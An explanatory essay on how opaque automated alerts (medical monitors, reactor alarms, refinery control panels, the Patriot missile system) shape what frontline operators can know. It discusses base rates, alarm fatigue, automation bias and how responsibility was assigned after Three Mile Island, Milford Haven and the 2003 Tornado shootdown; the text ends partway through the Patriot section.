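# Opaque automated alerts: what frontline operators see and who answers when they act

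## How data become an alert, and what the operator is not shown

An automated alert is a message from a machine that calls for a person's attention or action. It may be a light on a panel, a score beside a patient's name, a red icon on a chart of ships or a text message to a school principal. Sensors, records or cameras supply far more data than anyone could monitor, and software sorts those data and passes on a small part. The *frontline operator* is the nurse, officer, watchkeeper or principal who receives the alert and must act on it, dismiss it or pass it on, often within minutes and sometimes within seconds.

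Opaque alerts are older than modern AI. Reactor control rooms had panels of them in the 1970s, and many systems still use rules that would fit on one line. Machine learning has added alerts that even the engineers who built the system may struggle to explain. With both kinds, the operator usually sees the conclusion but not how the system reached it. Designers leave this out partly on purpose, because an operator who had to read all of it would have no time to act. But when an alert proves wrong, or an operator dismisses one that was right, people ask why the operator did not know better, and a fair answer depends on what was on the screen at the time.

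### From sensor to message

In this example, the blood oxygen of a premature baby in intensive care falls for half a minute at three in the morning. The equipment is of a familiar type, but the numbers are invented.

A sensor on the baby's foot shines light through the skin, and the monitor uses that light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. The monitor averages over several seconds, so a very short dip vanishes and a longer one looks shallower than it was. The alert also takes no account of anything without a sensor, such as the colour of the baby's skin or the feed that ended a minute ago. In *Deep opacity and AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) notes that hospitals normally record the continuous stream of data from babies in neonatal care only at intervals, or use it only for alarms, and so discard almost all of it. When researchers working with medical experts analysed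 the full stream, they found patterns that preceded potentially fatal conditions and appeared before any symptom.

Next, the monitor combines data from different sensors. It compares the pulse at the foot with the heart rate from electrodes on the chest, and if the two disagree, the software may discount the oxygen reading on the assumption that the baby kicked. The resulting single figure does not show that the sensors disagreed.

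The system then applies an inference or rule to the data. This monitor simply averages the oxygen level over the last ten seconds. In other systems, a statistical model may compute a score from dozens of inputs, or measure how far a ship or a patient departs from a pattern of normal behaviour, in which case the result is an *anomaly flag*. Each method reduces many readings to one number, which doesn't show which readings raised or lowered it.

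A *threshold* turns the number into a yes or a no. If the threshold is 88 per cent, a reading of 87.9 sets off the same alarm as a reading of 60, while 88.1 sets off nothing. From the alarm alone, the operator can't tell how far below the threshold a reading fell, or whether other readings came close to it.

The next step is *suppression*, which withholds alerts that the designers judged redundant or unimportant. If the nurse silenced an alarm for this baby a minute ago, and the monitor stays quiet for two minutes as a result, somebody across the room can't tell that silence from the silence of a healthy baby's monitor. Ranking then sorts the remaining alerts. On a unit with twelve babies, a yellow alarm for this one drops below a red alarm for another, so its place in the list depends on the other babies' alarms as much as on this baby's condition.

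Finally, the machine sounds a tone and displays the words "Bed 4, low oxygen". The message omits the length of the dip, the possible kick, the size of the margin and the alarm silenced a minute earlier, though all of these may still be in the machine, perhaps two screens away.

### Four sources of opacity

Philosophers usually define opacity relative to a person and a moment. In Paul Humphreys's definition, which Müller quotes, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. In a later version, by Durán and Formanek, opacity depends on whether the person can access and survey the steps of the justification. Time matters a good deal for alerts because a nurse might be able to reconstruct the whole chain from data to alert in a morning, yet have no access to it in the twenty seconds she has to decide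 whether to run.

The best-known classification of opacity comes from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with mechanisms such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Burrell separates three forms. In the first, a company or a state keeps the workings secret. In the second, the workings are available to a person who lacks the training to read them. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, compares this person to a motorist who lifts the bonnet and understands no more than before. In the third, the model is of a kind and size that no human reasoning can follow, whatever the person's training.

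A frontline operator can face a fourth kind of opacity, *interface opacity*, which arises because the display leaves out evidence, rules or uncertainty that the system holds. It can occur even when nothing is secret, the operator understands the system and the model is simple. The manufacturer of the oxygen monitor may print its rule in the manual, and every nurse on the unit may understand it. A nurse who hears the tone from the far end of the room still cannot tell whether the reading was 87 or 60, or whether the sensors disagreed. Replacing a neural network with a simple rule would not give her that information.

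Interface opacity covers only what the machine has and the operator does not see, so a designer can fix it without a better sensor or model. *Owning Attention*, an essay on alert design from Kitchen Soap, a blog for software engineers, describes a case that falls outside this definition. The approach to a runway at Cincinnati passes over a rising riverbank, and the slope sets off the ground-proximity warning in the cockpit because the warning system cannot detect that the ground levels out at the runway. Pilots who know the airport ignore the warning. This is not interface opacity, because the system never had the missing fact.

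Müller's scheme includes a similar case, which he calls "shallow opacity", where an institution could find out the reasons for an output but the person on the other side never learns them, as when a bank reports only that the system has declined an application. He treats this as an exercise of power and adds that users are not responsible for the output because they have no control over it. That seems right for the refused customer but fits the nurse poorly. She has no more control over the output than the customer has, but she acts on it, and her employer will expect her to explain what she did. The motive often differs too, since a designer may have left information off her screen to help her.

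Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy, and a course can provide missing training. An overly complex model needs a simpler substitute or better tools for analysing it, and an opaque interface needs a different screen. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), written about the operators of computer networks, gives a usable list of what that screen should show, none of which appears in an alert such as "Bed 4, low oxygen": the information behind a recommendation, the assumptions, the checks that passed or failed, and the remaining uncertainty.

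The omission weakens a common argument for having a person make the final decision. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) imagines security services that use an opaque system to flag possible threats and leave a human to decide what happens next. That human can stop an unforeseen error before it leads to tragedy, but only if she has something other than the flag to go on. Otherwise she can't tell whether the flag is wrong, and her decision only delays the response and puts her name on it.

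### The case for leaving things out

The literature on *data overload*, the state in which more information arrives than a person can sort in the time available, is a long argument against showing operators everything. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998), a report for the US Air Force with a journal version in 2002, draws on studies of space mission control, cockpits, nuclear plants and operating theatres. It starts from Herbert Simon's remark that attention, not information, is scarce. When lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, every alarm light in front of one controller came on together. Nothing was hidden from him, but he recalled that the lights were "absolutely no help at all". Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station, which is too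 many for anyone to read.

So a display that shows everything also hides things. Woods and colleagues call this the data availability paradox, in which technology keeps increasing the data people can reach while their ability to interpret them hardly grows. They observe that accident reports repeatedly describe cases where all the necessary data were physically present but nobody could put them together in time.

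Woods and colleagues argue that the hard part of dealing with too much data is finding out which data matter, when that depends on everything else that is going on. They think it is mistaken to diagnose the problem as clutter, which would call for showing less, and incomplete to diagnose it as a lack of time, which would call for software to do some of the reading. In their example, a message that a certain valve is closed may be a plain status report. The same message indicates a fault if the valve should be open, and an emergency if the valve is on the only working supply line to a tank that is running low.

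During the Apollo 11 landing, an astronaut read out the code 1202 from the computer display, and the first reply from mission control was "What's a 1202?" Controllers could not tell from the number alone whether an alarm was trivial or a reason to abandon the landing, so they had written themselves rules for telling the two apart. They could disregard an alarm that occurred once, and they could also disregard one that kept recurring as long as the other indicators looked healthy.

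The strongest objection to filtering is that whoever writes a suppression rule has to judge in advance what will be unimportant, and that judgement fails in the situations the writer did not imagine. Woods and colleagues mention a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because its decisive piece of data is worthless on nearly every other day. They also point out that when an item is removed from one display, the operator still needs it and has to look for it elsewhere, usually when she is busiest.

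They propose instead to arrange data before cutting them. In the words of the 2002 version, organisation precedes selectivity. Their favourite illustration is a 1977 printout from a radio telescope in Ohio. It showed signal strengths in fifty columns, one for each channel, with a new character every twelve seconds. Digits stood for low levels above the background and letters for higher ones, starting with A for 10. Jerry Ehman saw the run 6, E, Q, U, J, 5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" beside it. The signal had risen to thirty times the background and then fallen, as expected when a fixed source in the sky drifts through the telescope's beam. Nobody had programmed an alert for this pattern, but the crude layout kept neighbouring values next to each other, so an expert could see it at a glance.

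Ehman, however, had years of practice and no deadline. A night nurse with twelve cots doesn't have time to read everything the machine computes, or the training to interpret most of it, so she can't do her job without some filtering. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a tool that ranks health data for human reviewers, with the design goal of neither oversimplifying the display nor overloading the reader. There is probably no more specific general rule, because how much to leave out depends on who is reading and how long they have.

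### What the threshold settles in advance

One omission can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a system checks 10,000 events, of which 10 are real instances of the danger it is meant to find. The *base rate*, the share of checked events that are real instances, is 1 in 1,000. With a loose threshold, the system catches 90 per cent of the real instances and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other events. With a strict threshold, it catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent.

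| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 8% | about 38% |
| Real events without an alert | 1 | 4 |

The share of alerts that are correct is the *positive predictive value*. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real events that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, the value is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). For the loose threshold that gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or roughly 8 per cent. Many people find this surprising in a detector that catches nine dangers in ten and flags only one harmless event in a hundred, but the value is low because there are 9,990 harmless events.

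Stefan Axelsson (1999) worked through the same problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper assumes a small installation that each day logs a million records and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every trace and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, that share falls to about 2 per cent. The share depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, so improving detection barely helps. Designers also can't set the two rates independently, because a detector adjusted to catch more break-ins also flags more harmless records.

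Arithmetic alone cannot settle which threshold is better. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds three more real events but adds about 90 false alarms, or 30 wasted responses for each extra danger found. That may be acceptable when monitoring a baby's breathing, but it is harder to justify if each response sends a team of armed police. Someone makes this judgement, knowingly or not, before the system goes live, and the operator sees neither the choice nor its consequences. An alert that is right 8 times in 100 can look exactly the same on the screen as one that is right 38 times in 100.

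The operator cannot get the figure from the manufacturer's accuracy tests either, because it depends on how common real events are where the system is used. If the loose detector moves from a site with 10 real events in 10,000 to one with 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts will be correct, even though its code is unchanged.

### Ignoring alerts and trusting them

*Alarm fatigue* is the slower or weaker response that sets in after many false or useless alerts. Axelsson expected that if only a small share of alarms were true, a security officer would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. This was his opinion rather than a measurement, but he cited lore among security people that the best time to defeat an ordinary burglar alarm is during the working day, when staff are used to false alarms. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in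 MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes the same pattern among teams that monitor machine-learning software, where repeated alerts that call for no action reduce trust and lead some teams to ignore the monitoring or turn it off. In a study that Kitchen Soap quotes, physicians changed the temperature setting on an operating room device to stop its alarm.

The word "fatigue" can mislead because it suggests a failing in the person. According to Kitchen Soap, several studies found that most pilots delay their reaction to a ground-proximity warning because they first look out of the window to see whether it is genuine. The US aviation regulator calls this "delayed GPWS response syndrome". Checking is sensible when a source is often wrong, but this warning exists for the occasions when there is no time to check.

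*Automation bias* is the opposite tendency, to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by government agencies, reports that people in many fields defer to algorithmic recommendations even when their job is to check them. It suggests random audits to catch officials who approve cases faster than anyone could read them, though approval speed would depend as much on an official's caseload as on the official's care. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws a related point from earlier research: an operator may keep formal responsibility for the final decision while the system shapes their judgement by shifting their attention and confidence.

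The bias also applies when there is no alert. Under the strict threshold in the table, about 9,984 events pass without an alert. Only 4 of them are real, and those 4 do the damage. An operator who takes the absence of an alert to mean safety will be right 99.96 per cent of the time, so experience will confirm the habit almost every day.

An operator can therefore make a mistake by dismissing a real alert or by acting on a false one, and may do both in one shift. Once everyone knows which alerts were real, either mistake is easy to describe as carelessness.

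### Five meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the nurse hears the tone for bed 4, assumes it is another kick and silences it, and the baby suffers lasting harm. Was she responsible? "Responsible" has at least five meanings, and people arguing about alerts tend to switch between them.

She was one of the *causes* of the harm, as were the engineer who chose the averaging period and the committee that set the threshold at 88 per cent. Having a *duty* is different from being a cause. She had to respond to alarms with reasonable care, the hospital had to train and staff the unit, and the manufacturer had to supply a safe product. *Blame* depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on whether they could have acted otherwise. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and answer for an action to someone who can impose consequences, such as an employer or a professional board. A person may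 have to give that account and still not be to blame. *Liability* is legal responsibility to pay for or otherwise remedy the harm. It can fall on a party who did nothing wrong, as when the law makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake.

*Update Opacity* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital registrar uses an automated triage system four days after an update changed how it treats elderly patients. Nobody has told him about the change. A patient who needed intensive treatment is sent for observation instead, and deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Both have met their formal duties, but neither can show that the registrar knew what he needed to know when he made the decision. The harm has several causes, and hardly anyone can be blamed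 for it.

The registrar still tends to be held accountable. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, states the usual rule that accountability follows the decision-maker, so a clinician who reviews and endorses an output remains accountable for it. This rule gives the patient a person to turn to, but it assumes that the clinician really reviewed the output. If the screen showed nothing to review, the clinician who endorses the output becomes accountable for it without knowing what it was based on.

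*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that opacity will remain one of the most serious obstacles for victims, who must prove that a fault or defect caused their injury when even experts cannot explain how the system reached its output. Interface opacity is less of an obstacle for victims, because the information the operator wasn't shown existed and may still be in a log. But it can be worse for the operator, because investigators with weeks to spend will read about the margins, conflicting sensors and suppressed alarms, and may forget that she had only a tone and three words to act on.

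The seven cases that follow range from a reactor control room in 1979 to a school in Maryland. In each, four questions help to distinguish the two positions: what the designers simplified, why they simplified it, what the operator could have checked in the time available, and who answered for what happened.

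## Control-room alarms at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, a power station on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial operation for three months when part of its core melted on 28 March 1979. The accident began at four in the morning, when two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. As designed, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened when pressure rose in the cooling circuit. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it jammed open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

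### The relief-valve light

A light on the operators' panel showed that the control system had sent the signal to close this valve, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that they relied on the light, did not heed other indications and so were unaware that the valve had failed.

The light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, but it looked like a report of the valve's position. This is not quite a case of interface opacity, because no sensor measured the position directly, so there was no position reading for the interface to leave out. The difference between a command and its result rarely matters, since valves nearly always move when the signal comes, but it does matter when a valve sticks, which is also when an operator most needs the light.

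Other instruments showed signs of the leak, but the operators had to interpret them. Water in this type of reactor stays liquid far above its normal boiling point because it is under high pressure. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, regulates that pressure. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole circuit held. The relief valve was at the top of the tank. As water escaped, the pressure fell, some of the water around the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level there rose while the circuit as a whole was losing water.

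Rising water level and falling pressure together pointed to a leak at the top of the pressuriser, but the operators' training had conditioned them to watch the level, which on its own suggested too much water. They worried about the plant "going solid", which means that water fills the pressuriser completely and leaves no steam to absorb changes in pressure. So when the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

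The panel also displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water. Anyone with a table of steam properties can use those two figures to work out whether the water is boiling, but nothing on the panel did the calculation, which made this a plain case of interface opacity. Some other important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales because they had not been designed to follow an accident.

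More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One shift supervisor, whose testimony the President's Commission cites, said that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, so a lit alarm can't have been much of a sign that something had just gone wrong. A printer recorded the alarms, which might have let someone work out what had happened first. But the Commission found that it ran more than an hour behind events, so a printed line could describe a state of the plant that had long since changed. At one point the printer jammed and lost part of the record.

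The investigators had better information than the operators. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had installed a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. The recorder preserved a large amount of data, which helped the investigators reconstruct the accident. The federal regulator did not require plants to have such a recorder.

The operators at Three Mile Island could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same line, known as the block valve. They had more time to think of this than a nurse has to answer a monitor, but they lacked a reason to think there was a leak. Their emergency procedure did not state that a stuck relief valve would keep leaking until somebody closed the block valve. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and operators there closed the block valve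 after about 20 minutes.

### How the inquiries divided responsibility

The President's Commission found that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, and it called their action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. Other investigations concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The Commission disagreed, and it spent much of its report on why trained people had acted as they did.

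Some of those reasons were in the operators' training and written procedures. The training may have been adequate for normal running, but it left even senior operators unprepared for anything so confusing. The procedures were also inadequate, because a reader could take them as instructions to do what the operators did.

At Davis-Besse, too, operators had wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because they trusted the rising water level. That plant was running at only 9 per cent power and came to no serious harm. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the supplier, wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. He urged the company to make sure operators received clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had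 separately analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and both Babcock & Wilcox and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), received his analysis. An NRC official pointed out the likely mistake in January 1978. Neither the company nor the regulator passed any of this on to the utilities.

Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, recognised during the design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but the problem remained when the reactor started up. The firm also never systematically considered how well the control room would work in a serious accident. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility, Metropolitan Edison, took no corrective action. Its managers also allowed the plant to run with many instruments out of calibration and maintenance tags hanging over the panel.

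The President's Commission also found that the regulator, the NRC, was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to safety overall. If the NRC labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it applied to several plants, it could finish licensing any one of them without solving it. It had also concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do anything significant, and neglected small leaks, during which operators have plenty of time to make mistakes. A 1974 federal study had already shown that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The Commission argued that, on that study's figures, an accident like this one was to be expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had by then accumulated.

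The Commission thought that an accident like this one was eventually inevitable, whether or not operator error "explained" this particular one, and attributed the underlying shortcomings to the utility, the suppliers and the regulator. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) studied the control room's equipment and people together for the NRC's own Special Inquiry Group in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*.

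### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), an influential argument about blame, takes the Three Mile Island accident of forty years earlier as its first case. Elish starts from the observation that designers, managers, regulators, the machinery and the operator share control over an automated system, so the operator may control much less than an outsider supposes. But the operator is the person closest to an accident, and journalists and officials tend to focus on what that person did. Someone who had little power to prevent the harm then takes the blame, while the technology and the organisations behind it keep their reputations. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here a human protects the technological system. She allows that this can happen unintentionally as well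 as by design.

Elish's evidence from Three Mile Island is mostly about the press. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. An Associated Press report on the NRC's findings opened with the claim that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed. Elish notes that the coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the NRC. The President's Commission later faulted management and the NRC, among others, and both had an interest in seeing operators blamed.

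Much of the technical record also supports her. The light misled the operators, the tank they used to judge the amount of water stayed full, and the people who had known about the danger had not told them. But her account conflicts with the record on one point. Someone had left two emergency feedwater valves shut after a test two days earlier, which kept backup water from the steam generators. Elish writes that no control-room indicator was linked to the valves' position, but according to the President's Commission, there were two lights. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to discover that the valves were shut and open them. Overlooking a light is a different problem from not having one, although the utility was at least as much to blame for the tag as the operators were.

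Elish defines the moral crumple zone in terms of a person who had limited control over an automated system. That definition also needs some care at Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps came on by themselves and the operators overrode them. The operators had a great deal of control, probably too much, but they lacked a true picture of the plant. Elsewhere Elish speaks of operators with limited "knowledge, capacity, or control", and her argument is stronger in that wider form. An operator who has full control of a pump but is wrong about the water is hardly better placed than one with no control, and will look far guiltier afterwards.

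The main official inquiry did not put all the blame on the operators either. Elish quotes its remark that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures", and she takes this as a contrast between failing people and working technology. But the human failures in that report include those of managers, engineers and regulators. She acknowledges that expert reports complicated the story, but claims that the popular version survived them. Her example is a journalist who said in a 1999 television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. The Commission found much the same about the causes of the accident. The journalist's statement is unfair only if listeners hear it as assigning blame, as many probably did.

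Elish also says that the operator bears moral and legal responsibility. For Three Mile Island, she describes damage to the operators' reputation but names nobody who lost a job, a licence or a lawsuit. The case is therefore decent evidence for her claim about moral responsibility, but very little evidence that operators bear legal responsibility.

### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A thunderstorm had upset the plant that morning, and the operators spent several hours trying to bring it back under control. During that time the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. This was the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island, but it had a similar effect on the operators. Liquid kept entering a part of the plant that it could not leave by the normal route, and it ended up in the flare system, which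 burns off unwanted gas. A drum meant to catch stray liquid in that system overfilled, a pipe failed, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated and reported in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the control panel graphics did not give operators the overviews of the process they needed, and that too many alarms made their response less effective. The two faults made each other worse. An overview might have shown that more liquid was entering one section than leaving it. Without one, operators had to piece the situation together from separate screens while new alarms kept interrupting them.

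Most of the other failings on HSE's list were the company's: it maintained plant and instruments poorly and made a modification without assessing the possible consequences. The failing most attributable to the operators was trying to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Even that decision depends partly on what a company expects of its operators and on whether they can tell from the screens how serious the situation is.

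The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) advised other plants to limit the total number of alarms to what the operator at the control board can effectively monitor. It also advised them to fit critical high-level alarms to flare drums, so that somebody starts removing the liquid before the drum overfills. Both recommendations are sensible, but a plant that follows them has to remove old alarms to make room for a new one, and someone has to decide which to remove.

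### Thinning out the alarms

Engineers call the main method *alarm rationalisation*. A team goes through every alarm in the plant and asks what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it and what will happen if nobody acts. If the operator doesn't need to do anything, the message goes into a log instead of appearing as an alarm. The team gives each remaining alarm a priority based on how serious the consequences are and how quickly they arrive. It can then group alarms that share a cause, so that one message stands for several, and write suppression rules, for example to withhold a low-flow alarm when the pump is off and low flow is expected. Operators can also silence a nuisance alarm for a fixed time, after which it comes back automatically. The industry calls this *shelving*.

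Three documents set out this practice. EEMUA 191 is a British guide from an association of equipment users, ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. Their target rates are broadly similar. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator is acceptable in normal operation, and more than about ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Three Mile Island had over 100 alarms in the first few minutes of the accident, at least ten times that limit.

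These rates measure the burden on the operator but not whether the right alarms got through, so a plant could fully meet them by turning off the wrong ones.

Suppose a feed pump stops and twelve alarms follow within half an hour, one for the pump and eleven for low flow, low pressure and low level downstream. The operator needs only the pump alarm, so the engineers write a rule that withholds the other eleven whenever the pump is off. The next time the pump stops, the screen shows only "Feed pump off", and the operator restarts it four minutes later.

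Some months later the pump stops again, and this time a drain valve on a vessel further along has also stuck open. The vessel normally empties slowly after the pump stops, so its low-level alarm comes on after about twenty minutes. With the drain open, the level reaches the alarm threshold in three. An operator who could pick out the early alarm from the rest would have a clue to the second fault, but the rule suppresses that alarm along with the other ten. The screen again shows "Feed pump off", as it did on the harmless night, so the operator has no reason to check the vessel.

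The rule reduced the number of alarms as intended, but it also hid some that operators might need. Its designers could reduce this problem by displaying the number of withheld alarms beside the message, with the list one click away. They could also let the level alarm through if it comes on much sooner than a stopped pump would explain. That second remedy works only for combinations of faults that someone has thought of in advance, which is the general weakness of filtering. If the "pump off" signal comes from the command to stop rather than from the pump itself, the rule also repeats the mistake of the relief-valve light, and hides eleven alarms at once.

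Software that learns to group alarms, or a language model that summarises them in a sentence, would make it harder to check which alarms are withheld. With a written rule, an engineer can at least list them beforehand. A generated summary may leave out different things each time, so the operator would also need to be able to see the individual alarms, in the order they came on.

### A recent test with operators

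There is some experimental evidence that thinning out alarms helps. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, some were staff who knew the process, and the average age was 25. They were split into four equal groups. The first had no aids, the second had rationalised alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI decision-support system. The researchers analysed data from 87 participants.

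Each participant faced three faults. The first two, in a storage tank, raised few alarms, and rationalisation made no detectable difference to the error rate in either. The third was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker out in the plant could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute test ended. The group with rationalised alarms made fewer errors here, defined as letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (*p* = 0.034). If rationalisation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in a hundred. That group's final outcomes were also less severe, though this result just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05.

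This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The researchers made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, so one or two should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Seven were below that threshold, but the result on errors was among the less certain of them. The participants were also mostly students who expected something to go wrong within minutes, while a real operator may wait months for a flood of alarms.

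Amazu and colleagues report that the second group had longer response times during the flood and treat this as a drawback. But they define response time in that scenario as the time of the last action before the temperature spiked, so a longer time means the operator held the reactor steady for longer. Putting the procedures on screen added little in the flood. The third group acknowledged fewer alarms than the second, and the outcomes were about equally severe.

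When an operator clicks to acknowledge an alarm, the plant's log records it, and that log is one of the first things investigators read after an accident. In the alarm flood, people with rationalised alarms acknowledged more alarms than those without and made fewer errors, although the researchers had suggested that acknowledging many alarms may be a sign that an operator has failed to pick out the critical one.

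## The Patriot missile system's false classifications in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had falsely classified the aircraft as a missile. The crew had about one minute to decide whether the symbol on their radar screen was a missile coming straight at them, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to discover a leak. Ten days later, another false classification by a Patriot system led to the death of an American pilot.

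### From radar track to labelled threat

Patriot's basic unit is the battery, which has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sit at screens. The Army manual *FM 44-100-2* lists detection, tracking, classification and identification among the radar's functions. Classification means working out what an object is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identification means working out whose it is.

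The software follows each object as a track and compares the track with stored criteria. One set of criteria describes an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions and so threatens the battery itself. These criteria cover the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query. The ground station sends this query as a signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically, which a missile never does. When a track fits the profile and there is no reply, the screen shows the symbol for an anti-radiation missile.

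The next step depends on the operating mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where it is far more likely to misidentify an object. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step.

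Classification rules can fit a friendly aircraft even when nothing has malfunctioned. If engineers write criteria for a missile that dives steeply, then widen them to include one that descends more gently, the criteria will also cover more of the ways an ordinary aircraft descends to land. Loosening a threshold can likewise include more missiles but also more friendly aircraft.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

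The Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet when its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, lists those criteria first among eight contributory factors. They were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

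An IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. Even so, the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Some power failures of this kind might not show up in the cockpit, so the two airmen may have had no warning. A procedure existed for flying home without IFF, but they could have used it only if they had known that theirs had failed.

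Coalition aircraft used two forms of IFF, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Ministry of Defence counts the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a Mode 1 query would also have gone unanswered if the power to the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed completely.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked voice and data links and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had these links. The Board thought the wider picture would probably have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The missing information had never reached the battery's computer, so an opaque interface did not cause this part of the problem.

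According to the Board, the crew had a symbol and a missing reply to go on. The missing reply could not confirm the symbol, because the system had used it as one of the criteria for assigning that symbol. The symbol also could not show how broad those criteria were. Hawley reports that after the war the Army began teaching crews how to query the system to confirm or refute a classification. The system therefore probably held some useful evidence in March 2003 that the crew had not learned to ask for.

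### What a minute allows

The Board put the decision time at about one minute. Cummings (2006) writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that Patriot operators have only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The two figures may refer to different steps, but the Board examined this launch, so its figure is the better guide to what the crew that fired on the Tornado could have done.

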